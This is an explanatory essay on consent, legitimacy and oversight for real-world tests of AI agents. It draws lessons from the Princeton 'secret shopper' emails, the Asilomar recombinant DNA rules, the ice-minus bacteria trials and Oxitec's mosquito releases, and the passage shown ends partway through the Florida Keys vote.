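# Consent and Legitimacy in Real-World Tests of Autonomous AI Agents

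## Field tests, affected people and the forms of consent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or driving a car. Developers usually test an agent first in a closed setting, on invented tasks with invented customers. A field test is a trial in which the agent can affect people, organisations or environments outside the tester's control. Field tests raise the question of whose permission the tester needs, which arose earlier in medicine and biology. Drug trials usually rely on informed consent, meaning that each participant freely agrees to take part after being told the purpose, the risks and the right to withdraw. Informed consent is poorly suited to tests that affect people nobody recruited.

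Suppose a company wants to test how well its purchasing agent bargains, so it has the agent write to 1,000 small businesses, such as florists, garages and print shops, offering to buy at a discount. Some owners ignore the message, while others check their stock, work out a price and write back. If the 1,000 owners spend an average of ten minutes each, the test takes about 167 hours of their time, roughly a month of full-time work, and the company may never buy anything.

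The thirty customers who signed up to let the agent shop for them are participants, because the tester recruited them and knows who they are. The online marketplace that agreed to carry the messages is a host, meaning an organisation or community that lets a test run on its own premises, network or platform. The florist is a bystander, because the test can affect her and no one recruited her. The real customer who waits while she answers and the rival supplier who loses an order are also bystanders. A florist who signs up beforehand becomes a participant, even if the agent sends her the same message.

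In December 2021, researchers from Princeton University and Radboud University were studying how websites handle requests under European and Californian privacy law. Their automated system emailed site operators questions that imitated those of real users. The emails did not mention Princeton or research, according to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. They asked for a reply within 45 days, and some recipients feared a regulator or a lawsuit. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) reprinted an objection from Jeff Kosseff, a professor of cybersecurity law, that many businesses would have to pay outside lawyers to answer. The lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, apologised and ended the mailings, and the team deleted the responses.

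The system sent a message describing the study to addresses it rated as fairly likely to be correct, and sent the imitation inquiries to addresses it rated as even more likely to be correct. In hindsight, this design is odd because the recipients it had identified most reliably got the least disclosure.

### What simulation misses

Developers test agents in real-world settings partly because language models, the cheaper alternative to human customers, imitate them poorly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer, in place of the usual model, in 165 customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark. They then compared 31 simulated users with these people. On a 0–100 index of resemblance to human behaviour and feedback, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of humans compared with one another scored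 92.7. The simulated customers were too polite and too uniform. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly adapted where a person would have objected. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect, with an agent's success rate varying by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, though Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

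None of this shows that a developer has to test on bystanders. The 451 people who exposed the faults of simulation were participants recruited through a crowd-work site. Recruits can also make real trades. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026) reported that the 69 employees each had $100 in gift cards, and that Claude interviewed them beforehand about what they would sell and how they wanted to bargain. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

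Recruits know they are in a test, so they cannot show how an unsuspecting person would react. A recruit playing a shopkeeper will not call her lawyer. The Princeton team meant to study privacy practices and was dismayed to find that its emails read as legal threats, a kind of problem that testers tend to discover only in the field. This is the best argument for field testing, and it is also a reason to start with a small batch of perhaps twenty messages before sending a thousand.

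### Six grades of permission

One way to rank permissions is by how surely a single person can keep the test away from herself. Individual informed consent comes first. The computer scientist Munindar Singh lists what makes it valid in Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*: among other things, the person communicates her agreement, acts without coercion, has true and complete beliefs about what she is agreeing to, and is neither misled by the party asking nor under its power. Consent of this kind can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as it makes the difference between borrowing and stealing. It can justify serious risks, provided they fall on the person who agreed. The florist can accept a wasted afternoon for herself but not for the garage next door. (The condition about power is a little awkward for a company that tests on its own staff, though with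 gift cards at stake it is hard to be much troubled.)

Host consent covers what the host controls, such as its servers, its shop floor and its employees' working hours. The marketplace can waive its own ban on automated accounts, but it probably cannot volunteer its sellers' time unless they had some part in the decision. A host's agreement means very little to the florist if she had no say in it.

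Community authorisation is permission for a whole group, given by a vote, a council, an elected body or a recognised representative. It suits risks that cannot be divided up household by household, and bioethicists have defended it for gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population. Unlike individual consent, it can justify exposing people who voted no, so the majority's power needs limits. It also requires a community with a way to decide as a group, which a thousand businesses picked from a web directory lack.

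Approval by a public authority is less direct than agreement from the people affected, but a regulator can act for strangers whom no one can list in advance. It can also attach conditions and withdraw the licence. Its approval is therefore the natural form of permission for tests that put the general public at risk, provided the regulator has examined the test and is accountable to the people who bear the risk. This approval need not replace individual agreement, and the EU's AI Act has its own rules on consent to real-world testing.

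Notice with a right to opt out is weaker and already common. Google makes automated calls to businesses for customers who want a price or a booking. It limits repeat calls for the same information and lets businesses opt out. PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search* reports that the service covers all but five US states and that Google monitors and records the calls. The service is a product, not a test, but the same arrangement would suit a test whose burdens are small and reversible. It could not justify much more, because it treats silence as consent. Singh criticises the "notice and choice" doctrine in online privacy, arguing that people cannot work out what they are accepting and have no power to negotiate it. An opt-out does not require even a click to accept, and a business that opts out after the first call has already taken part once.

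The weakest option is to ask for no permission at all. This can be defensible when the agent does nothing beyond ordinary life, such as reading a public price list, or when asking would spoil the result and the burden is tiny. Princeton University relied on the second defence, likening the emails to the "secret shopper" audits that researchers use to see how businesses treat ordinary customers. Kosseff accepted the value of such audits but objected to the burden of answering the emails. The defence fails on that point, because an audit that sends a small firm to its lawyer no longer imposes a small burden.

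### Who counts as a research subject

Universities have had formal rules on these matters for decades, but the rules mostly do not cover people like the florist.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) sets out ethical principles for medical research involving human participants, including research on identifiable human material or data. Researchers' duties to participants include consent, ethics review and compensation for harm. A discount offer to a print shop falls outside the Declaration's scope because it is not medical research and the shopkeeper is not a participant.

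The American rules reach beyond medicine. Federal agencies share a regulation known as the Common Rule, and the Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines its key terms. A living individual is a "human subject" if an investigator conducting research obtains information about them through intervention or interaction and uses, studies or analyses it. They are also a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them. "Research" is a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The policy applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates.

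The 1,000-business test falls outside each part of that text. A company that pays for its own product trial usually has no federal agency supporting it, so most such trials are not covered. A company with a federal grant could still argue that it wanted to fix its product, not to produce generalisable knowledge. If it planned to publish, it could still point to the phrase "about whom", because the tester interacts with the florist but collects information about the agent, such as how often it got a discount or broke off the exchange.

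This means that if the company also analyses how owners feel about haggling with a machine, the florist starts to look like a human subject. Her status depends on what the tester records, even though her afternoon is the same either way.

A university review board looked at the plan for the Princeton emails and determined that, under the definition, the study was not human subjects research. Princeton University explained that the study was about the policies and practices of websites and that the emails did not solicit personally identifiable information. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it meant that the people who would have to answer the emails got none of the protections that the rule gives to research subjects.

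### When everyone has to agree

One remedy would be to ask everyone for consent, regardless of the definitions. This is fairly feasible for the 1,000 businesses, because the tester has the mailing list and can remove any that refuse. Drug trials likewise continue without the people who decline to take part.

When a test cannot exclude people who refuse, as with a car on their street or particles released into their air, a single refusal stops the test for everyone. If 500 people live in the area and each independently refuses with probability 1%, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99^500, or about 0.66%. With 1,000 people it falls to about 1 in 23,000, and with 69 people, the size of Project Deal's group, it is about 50%. For a 50% chance that all 500 people agree, the refusal rate would have to be about 1 in 720.

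Real neighbours talk to each other, so their refusals are not independent. If refusals cluster, unanimous consent becomes more likely, reaching 99% in the extreme case where all 500 residents decide as one. However, a resident who knows that hers is the last missing signature has a reason to hold out for money, which makes unanimity less likely.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that it is morally questionable to give each affected individual a veto, however large the benefit to society. He considers a compromise from the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, in which a group with similar interests and exposure consents by proxy for the rest. Requiring the group to be unanimous would again give individuals a veto, but he doubts that a majority's agreement would still be informed consent.

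Since somebody has to decide for a group, we need to determine who belongs to it. One attractive answer is the all-affected principle, which says that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its most discussed modern treatment in 2007 and identified a central problem with it: often nobody can tell whom a decision affects until someone has made it.

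Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between an option that would affect only A and one that would affect only B. If only people actually affected may take part, A is entitled to a voice if the first option wins and B if the second does, so no one can say in advance whom to invite. The agent test raises the same problem because the company could write to florists or to garages. If it asks only the florists because they are on the list, it has already decided whom to write to before asking anyone.

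Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible agenda would probably affect. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts that, in principle, this would give everyone in the world a vote on everything. He adds that including too many people does no harm, since those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that such people often vote on prejudice or mistaken interests. Even random votes would not cancel out exactly. In Lagerspetz's example, 1,000 affected people vote alongside a million unaffected ones. If the million vote by coin toss, the standard deviation of their margin is 1,000 votes, so the affected group would lose about one time in six even if it voted unanimously.

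Lagerspetz concludes that the principle cannot draw the boundaries it was meant to draw, which seems right if it is used as a rule for deciding who gets a vote. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use for it, as a possible tripwire that signals a need to investigate when a decision damages people's important interests and they have no influence over it. They count more than votes as influence, including a right to speak and a duty on the decision-maker to review effects on outsiders. A company could meet that duty before it sent any emails. But it could not treat the neighbourhood as the natural unit, because an agent with an email account can reach a florist anywhere. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* argues that living nearby was only ever a stand-in for frequent and deep dealings with one another.

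### New technology as an experiment on society

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks. Prediction is of limited help, and although a technology is easy to change early on, it is entrenched by the time its effects are clear. David Collingridge formulated this control dilemma in 1980. Introducing an experimental technology is therefore an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one, and the useful question is how to run it responsibly. Van de Poel adapted the requirements of three codes for research on humans, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule, into sixteen conditions for doing so.

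| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment as far as reasonably possible; deliberate, gradual scaling-up; flexibility, without lock-in; no undermining of resilience |
| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
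| Respect for autonomy | Information for those exposed; approval by democratically legitimised bodies; influence over how the experiment runs; ability to withdraw |
| Justice | Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people; fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversal of harm or, failing that, compensation |

Van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimised body. He recognises that a majority could sacrifice a few people for the general good, and he relies on the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and on the conditions on justice, to prevent this.

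For the 1,000 businesses, the first condition requires the company to show that it could not have learned the same thing from recruited shopkeepers. The condition that participants be informed and able to withdraw rules out a fully covert test, or at least requires anyone who wants one to justify it. Democratic approval is the hardest condition to meet, since the businesses may be in a dozen jurisdictions and no existing body represents them.

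Van de Poel relaxed the medical rules because a new technology spreading through society often has no single experimenter and no list of subjects. A field test of an agent has both, which is another reason to be stricter here than he is. The developer chose the date, wrote the instructions and holds the addresses, so it can't claim that it had no way to find the people on the list and ask them. That excuse holds only for people affected indirectly, such as the florist's waiting customer.

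### Legal, legitimate, accepted

A test is legal if it breaks no law. The decision to run it is legitimate if it gives the people affected a reason to accept it even if they disagree with it. Legality and legitimacy often coincide because laws made by a legitimate authority carry moral force as well as penalties, as Goodin puts it. But the law may not cover a case. If a test takes up a florist's afternoon, a gap in the Common Rule gives her no reason to accept that. She might have a reason if a body accountable to her had approved the test, or if the burden were small, the purpose good and the sender easy to reach with a complaint.

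Public acceptance is distinct from consent and legitimacy. It is how people react to a test, which polls can measure. Acceptance is poor evidence of legitimacy when people do not know about the test, because they do not complain about something they have not noticed. Public anger does not prove that a test is illegitimate either, since a council can hear everyone out, vote fairly for a trial and still leave a third of the town furious.

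The Princeton researchers had submitted their plan to the proper board and received a ruling. The recipients were still angry, with good reason, because they bore the burden of a study they had no way to recognise. Mayer did not use the board's ruling as a defence in his apology. He wrote that he aimed to be beyond reproach in his methods and that he "fell short of that standard."

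## Gene splicing and the first open-air release, 1974 to 1987

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the product recombinant DNA and usually put it into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it each time it divides. If an altered bacterium escaped from a laboratory, the people it reached would be bystanders, and rules for research subjects would not protect them. No one could measure the danger without doing some of the experiments.

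In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. A colleague phoned to object that the bacterium lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research.

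Three years later Berg chaired a committee that asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee conceded in its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), that the worry rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would have to wait. Scientists universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

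### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most experiments could resume behind suitable barriers, but that some, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, should wait. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records their rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because the estimates were poor, protection was to start strict and change as evidence came in. Later phased testing of engineered organisms uses the same idea.

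An NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the next day. Full guidelines followed in June 1976, and they were stricter than Asilomar's, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. A scientist planning an experiment had to consult two scales. The physical scale ran from P1 to P4 and broadly followed the four grades of risk in the Asilomar statement, which called for these barriers:

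| 1976 level | Asilomar grade | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal risk | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| P2 | Low risk | The above, plus no pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| P3 | Moderate risk | The above, plus gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and low air pressure so that air flows into the room |
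| P4 | High risk | The above, plus air locks, a change of clothes, a shower on leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste |

The biological scale classified the bacteria. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which does poorly in the gut. EK2 meant a strain that biologists had weakened further, so that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions meant to imitate the outside world. EK3 strains had also passed tests in animals. The two scales backed each other up. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so if a litre spilled and one cell in 100 million survived, the walls and filters would still have to stop about 10,000 live cells.

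A scientist who wanted to move a gene into *E. coli* from a harmless bacterium that already swaps genes with it in nature needed only a P1 laboratory and an EK1 strain, because the experiment created little that was new. Cloning random pieces of mouse DNA required a P3 laboratory and an EK2 strain, because one of the pieces might contain a hidden virus that could infect people. Monkeys are more closely related to humans, so their viruses were more of a worry. Cloning random pieces of DNA from adult monkey tissue required raising one of the two barriers again, to P4 or EK3.

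The guidelines were at first binding only on research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. A company spending its own money did not have to follow them, much as it does not have to follow the Common Rule.

### Who was in the room

Berg chose the people invited to Asilomar. By Fredrickson's account, they were all among the elite of molecular biology, no organisation sent a representative, and the 16 journalists had to agree to file no stories until the meeting ended. In an open letter whose signatories included molecular biologists, the activist group Science for the People argued that the profession could not regulate this work wisely on its own and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a way to take part. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later complained that nobody had invited ecologists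 with a global point of view.

The agenda reflected who was invited. The summary statement covers laboratory accidents in detail, including who may pipette by mouth, but has very little on the possible effects of using the organisms on a large scale in industry or agriculture.

Fredrickson replies that critics should judge the conference by what people knew at the time. He would therefore exclude from the argument both the fact that the feared hazards had not appeared and the benefits that the technique had brought. It also counts in the scientists' favour that they stopped their own work voluntarily and published their reasons. This defence answers a charge of recklessness well, but it is weak against Science for the People, because the participants had the letter on the third morning and heard the same point from several lawyers that week, that the public would insist on a say. Fredrickson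 writes that the lawyers' talk of liability and outside regulators made the scientists more determined to close ranks. The next day they approved the statement by a show of hands, with four or five against, one of whom protested that he had not seen the final wording.

### A city reviews a laboratory

Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On 23 June 1976, the day NIH announced its guidelines, residents packed City Hall for a hearing called by the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He was an old enemy of Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard as a car park, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. After a second hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium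 by three months.

The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to decide who would sit on it. He told the council in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who didn't already have a view. He picked residents instead, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

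Sullivan asked them only whether research at the P3 level could harm public health in the city. None of them had done biological research, but they could hire consultants, ask for laboratory designs, and request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides, according to Cambridge Day. The Crimson reported 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation.

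The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under somewhat tighter rules than NIH's. In February 1977 the council voted 9–0, with Vellucci in favour, to turn nearly all of the board's proposals into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required an EK2 strain for every P3 experiment and banned anything that NIH classed as more hazardous than that combination. Laboratories had to test their altered bacteria for antibiotic resistance, try to detect whether bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. Each institution's biohazard committee had to include a community member with no tie to the institution. A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but the city could also close the facility.

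George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". The Harvard Crimson reported that Matthew Meselson, the head of Harvard's biochemistry department, who supported the research, was also impressed. Wald's praise is the better evidence because the board had decided against him, while Meselson might have thought less of the board if it had rejected the research.

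Several things probably helped. The council had stopped the work first, so refusal was possible and the universities had a reason to explain themselves. Researchers set up counters on the street and showed council representatives around their laboratories. No board member's career depended on the answer. The opponents also got a limit on how hazardous the research could be and a committee that would continue after the controversy ended. If NIH later moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the city committee still had to approve it. This requirement soon became relevant, because NIH was proposing looser rules by the time the committee inspected Harvard's finished laboratory, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed* (1978).

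The process had faults. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists in favour had the more polished argument as well as the data, and a panel of amateurs may find it hard to tell polish from evidence. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard from the start, told the Crimson that almost all the debate was about accidents and that people ignored deliberate misuse. Cambridge was also an easy case in one respect, because the laboratory had a fixed location and most people near it already had a council that could represent them.

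### Bacteria against frost

The containment scales were useless for the first proposals to release altered organisms outdoors, because an organism meant to work in a field has to survive there.

Some bacteria that live on leaves, including *Pseudomonas syringae*, make a protein that seeds ice crystals, so that dew freezes on the plant at about −4 to −1°C. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleague Nickolas Panopoulos deleted the gene for this protein. They hoped to spray the "ice-minus" bacteria on young crops, where they would crowd out the natural kind and give the plants a few degrees of frost protection. Mutants without the protein also arise in nature, but the two scientists apparently expected the engineered version to be more stable.

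The 1976 guidelines had banned all deliberate release, and in 1978 NIH gave its director the power to make exceptions. Lindow and Panopoulos asked for one in September 1982, proposing six test sites. NIH invited public comments and received none. Its advisory committee voted 7 to 5 in favor, with two abstentions, and the director held off on approving the tests. They reapplied with one site, and the committee voted 19–0 in favor. In September 1983 three environmental groups and two individuals sued. One of the groups was the Foundation on Economic Trends, led by Jeremy Rifkin, the best-known opponent of genetic engineering. A federal judge blocked the field test in May 1984, a week before it was due to start.

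American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler*, Wright (1985) upheld the halt because NIH had not adequately studied the possible effects of the release. The minutes of the NIH committee contained one sentence about whether the bacteria would spread, taken almost word for word from the scientists' own application: few live cells would travel, and natural processes would limit their survival. The minutes did not cover what the surviving bacteria might do. Wright did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, and he lifted the lower court's wider ban on approving other releases.

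### Monterey and Tulelake

Advanced Genetic Sciences, an Oakland company that worked closely with Lindow, wanted to spray its own version, Frostban, on strawberries in Monterey County. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave permission in November 1985, and a federal court upheld the permit the following March, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). By then the county supervisors had imposed a temporary ban, and they later restricted such tests through zoning.

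It then came out that in February 1985, without telling the EPA, the company's staff had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its headquarters. The agency proposed $20,000 in fines and suspended the permit, as The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules* reported. John Bedbrook, the research director, told a congressional subcommittee that his researchers had not thought of this as a field test because the trees could contain the bacteria. He conceded that the company should have notified the agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits*. His explanation may well have been sincere, but it let the company decide for itself that its containment was good enough to put the test outside the rules.

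Lindow's own trial was planned for a site near Tulelake, a potato-farming town of about 1,000 people close to the Oregon border. The Los Angeles Times' *The Worries Build Over the Release of Bacteria Altered in the Laboratory* (1986) described two groups of opponents there. Some residents feared for their health and for the local waterfowl, and said that the university had not done proper toxicity tests and planned to check for spread only occasionally. The farmers mostly feared losing customers. Potatoes cost about $4.50 per 100 pounds to grow and sold for as little as $2, so the farmers could not afford a consumer boycott. They also saw little need for the product, since they could protect their fields from frost by spraying water.

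The supervisors of both neighbouring counties voted unanimously to oppose the test. But the university was a state agency, exempt from local zoning, and one supervisor said it had not acknowledged the resolutions. Residents went to a state court, which blocked the test in August 1986, two days before it was due to begin, because the test apparently failed to comply with California's environmental law.

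Both releases finally took place in April 1987. At Brentwood, east of San Francisco, vandals uprooted some of the strawberries a few hours before a company scientist in a white protective suit and respirator sprayed the plot. *Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987), a reporter's account from the scene, describes more than 60 EPA vacuum pumps sampling the air around a field the size of two tennis courts. Five days later, Lindow planted coated potatoes at Tulelake in a one-acre plot with a 50-foot buffer.

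No problems had appeared at Brentwood by the end of the test. Treated plants taken back to the company's laboratory survived temperatures several degrees lower than untreated ones. This was encouraging, but it did not show that the treatment could protect a crop from frost in the field. A second Frostban spraying that December also passed without incident.

### Was the resistance irrational?

*Strawberry Fields Forever* (1987), a Los Angeles Times editorial published days after the Brentwood spraying, complained that no amount of reason or fact would persuade the opponents. The clean results of the two trials seem to support the editorial, but they are very little evidence on their own. Even if each release had a 50% chance of doing damage, both would turn out fine a quarter of the time. The good reasons for confidence were biological, and people had them before 1987. The scientists had removed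 a gene and added nothing, and similar bacteria already lived on plants. Given these facts, the claim by one opponents' lawyer that the long-term effects "could be uncontrollably devastating" looks badly overstated.

The farmers' objection still holds, because shoppers might have thought the bacteria were dangerous even if they were not. A grower who expected no benefit and faced even a small chance of a boycott had a sensible reason to refuse, and a flawless safety record in the field would not have changed that. The editorial treated a dispute over who would bear the cost as one about microbiology.

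### What the delay bought

The years of delay were partly responsible for the review that made release defensible. NIH had been ready to approve the trial based on one borrowed sentence about dispersal, and by 1987 there were buffers, air samplers and a state agency duplicating the company's measurements. However, the number of sites was cut from six to one because of the NIH committee's own doubts, before anyone sued.

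Much of the delay also had little to do with examining the bacteria. The EPA approved the Frostban trial 18 months after the 1984 injunction, and the spraying came 17 months after that. Monterey's ban, the rooftop affair and the search for another site took up much of those 17 months. Baskin also blames federal agencies that had not yet decided how to regulate such releases. Meanwhile, both Lindow and the company field-tested frost-retarding bacteria made with older methods, such as chemicals and radiation. Regulators largely left these methods alone, even though their results were less predictable than those of gene splicing.

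The lawsuits also did little to resolve Tulelake's objections. Judges could ask whether an agency had studied dispersal, but no one was responsible for weighing a boycott against a product that local growers did not want. In May 1986 the university postponed the trial to assure residents and farmers that the experiment was safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bacterium Test Delayed*. They still had no say in the decision. A citizens' board like the one in Cambridge could have met for four months while the lawyers argued, without delaying the planting.

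## Engineered mosquitoes and the local vote, from 2009

The farmers at Tulelake never got to vote on the bacteria. Almost thirty years later, in November 2016, residents of the Florida Keys voted on a release of engineered mosquitoes. Voters across Monroe County, which covers the Keys, approved it, but those in the neighbourhood where the release was planned rejected it.

The mosquitoes came from Oxitec, a British company that the biologist Luke Alphey founded in 2002. Its target is *Aedes aegypti*, an invasive species that spreads dengue, Zika and yellow fever. The species makes up about 4% of the mosquitoes in the Keys but causes virtually all the mosquito-borne disease there, according to the FKMCD–Oxitec Mosquito Project's *Fact Sheet*. (FKMCD is the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District, a local body with its own tax and an elected board.)

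### How the mosquitoes work

Oxitec releases male mosquitoes, which do not bite. They mate with wild females and pass on a gene that kills the offspring. In the company's first strain, OX513A, the gene makes a protein that builds up until it poisons larvae of both sexes. The antibiotic tetracycline switches the gene off, so staff add it to the larvae's water to breed the insects in a laboratory.

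Suppose an area has 1,000 wild males and 1,000 wild females, and each generation would normally replace itself. If the company adds 1,000 engineered males, half the matings produce no surviving offspring, and the next generation has about 500 of each sex. Another 1,000 engineered males outnumber the wild ones two to one, which leaves about 167 of each sex. A third batch leaves about 24. Real populations fall more slowly because laboratory males are often worse at finding mates, wild mosquitoes fly in from outside, and the surviving larvae have more food.

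The second strain, OX5034, carries a gene that kills only daughters. Sons survive and pass it on, so it lasts for some generations after releases stop, but unlike a gene drive, it is not built to spread. A son with one copy passes it to half his offspring, and any daughters who get it die, so the share of males with the gene should halve each generation. Even if every male carried it at first, only about one in 1,000 would after ten generations. In *Scientific Standards and the Regulation of Genetically Modified Insects* (2012), Reeves, Denton and colleagues criticised how governments had approved such releases, but agreed that genes of this type would probably disappear without fresh releases.

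### Grand Cayman, 2009 and 2010

Oxitec and the Cayman Islands' Mosquito Research and Control Unit made the first release, of about 18,000 engineered males, on Grand Cayman in late 2009. These made up about 16% of the males in the area and fathered 9.6% of the larvae that researchers examined a few weeks later, according to Scientific American's *Genetically Modified Mosquitos Mate with the Locals*. The result showed that engineered males could find mates in the wild, but the release was too small to shrink the population.

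A much bigger release followed between May and October 2010. *80% suppression of a field mosquito population using engineered male mosquitoes* (Donnelly, 2012) reports that the team released 3.3 million males over 23 weeks and ended with 80% fewer mosquitoes than in nearby untreated areas. The site covered only 16 hectares. The campaign group GeneWatch objected that the team had needed far more mosquitoes than it expected, as Helen Mendes reported for SciDev.Net. This is a fair point about cost, although the population did fall.

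Most of the outside world heard about the releases in late 2010, about a year after the first one. Anthony James, a molecular biologist in California who was developing a related mosquito with Oxitec, learned of them when Alphey described them at a conference in Atlanta. Scientific American's *The Wipeout Gene* quotes Alphey's defence: "We only need the community, people on the island, to know about it." He had a point, since people in Atlanta would not be exposed to the mosquitoes, but his defence depends on what the islanders knew.

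Accounts differ on how much the public was told. Scientific American found that outreach had consisted of one five-minute television item and a pamphlet that called the mosquitoes sterile without mentioning genetic modification. It found no public meetings. *GM mosquito wild release takes campaigners by surprise* (2010) reports that Angela Harris of the mosquito unit told SciDev.Net there had been a newspaper article and a public consultation. Many readers who commented on the Cayman News Service's *GM mosquito trial strains ties in Gates-funded project* said they had known nothing, though one linked to a local newspaper report from October 2009 and another asked whether people expected someone to approach them individually. People angry enough to comment are not a representative sample of the island's 50,000 residents.

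The public record is better evidence. Reeves and colleagues searched the Cayman government's web pages in 2010 and found no regulatory documents on the trial. A risk analysis with no named author appeared on the UK Parliament's website in January 2011, after a member of the House of Lords asked questions. An islander who read the newspaper in 2009 could therefore have known a trial was coming but had no way to check whether anyone had properly examined its risks.

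One consultant told Scientific American that Oxitec had broken no laws, but the Cayman Islands had only a draft bill on engineered organisms, which the mosquito unit said it followed as if it were in force. The unit's director said in the Cayman News Service's *GM mosquito release not transparent, say scientists* that it also had a permit from the Department of Agriculture to import the eggs and release the offspring. Alphey argued that the government's prior informed consent satisfied the international protocol on engineered organisms. That consent came from a public authority and did not require anyone to tell the residents.

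### Two votes on one day

Key West had a dengue outbreak in 2009 and 2010, and the mosquito district began to consider releasing genetically modified mosquitoes there. Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues (2015), in *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified “Sterile” Mosquitoes, Key West*, found that only half the community knew of the proposal despite outreach and press coverage. Half of those who knew supported it.

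The district and Oxitec chose Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people on an island a mile east of Key West. KFF Health News reported that the company considered it a perfect site because seawater and the main highway cut its mosquitoes off from others. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a small trial of OX513A in 2016. Opponents demonstrated outside the district's office and ran an online petition open to people anywhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Genetically modified mosquitoes Florida neighborhood votes no* (2016) pictured one of them, Mila de Mier of Key West.

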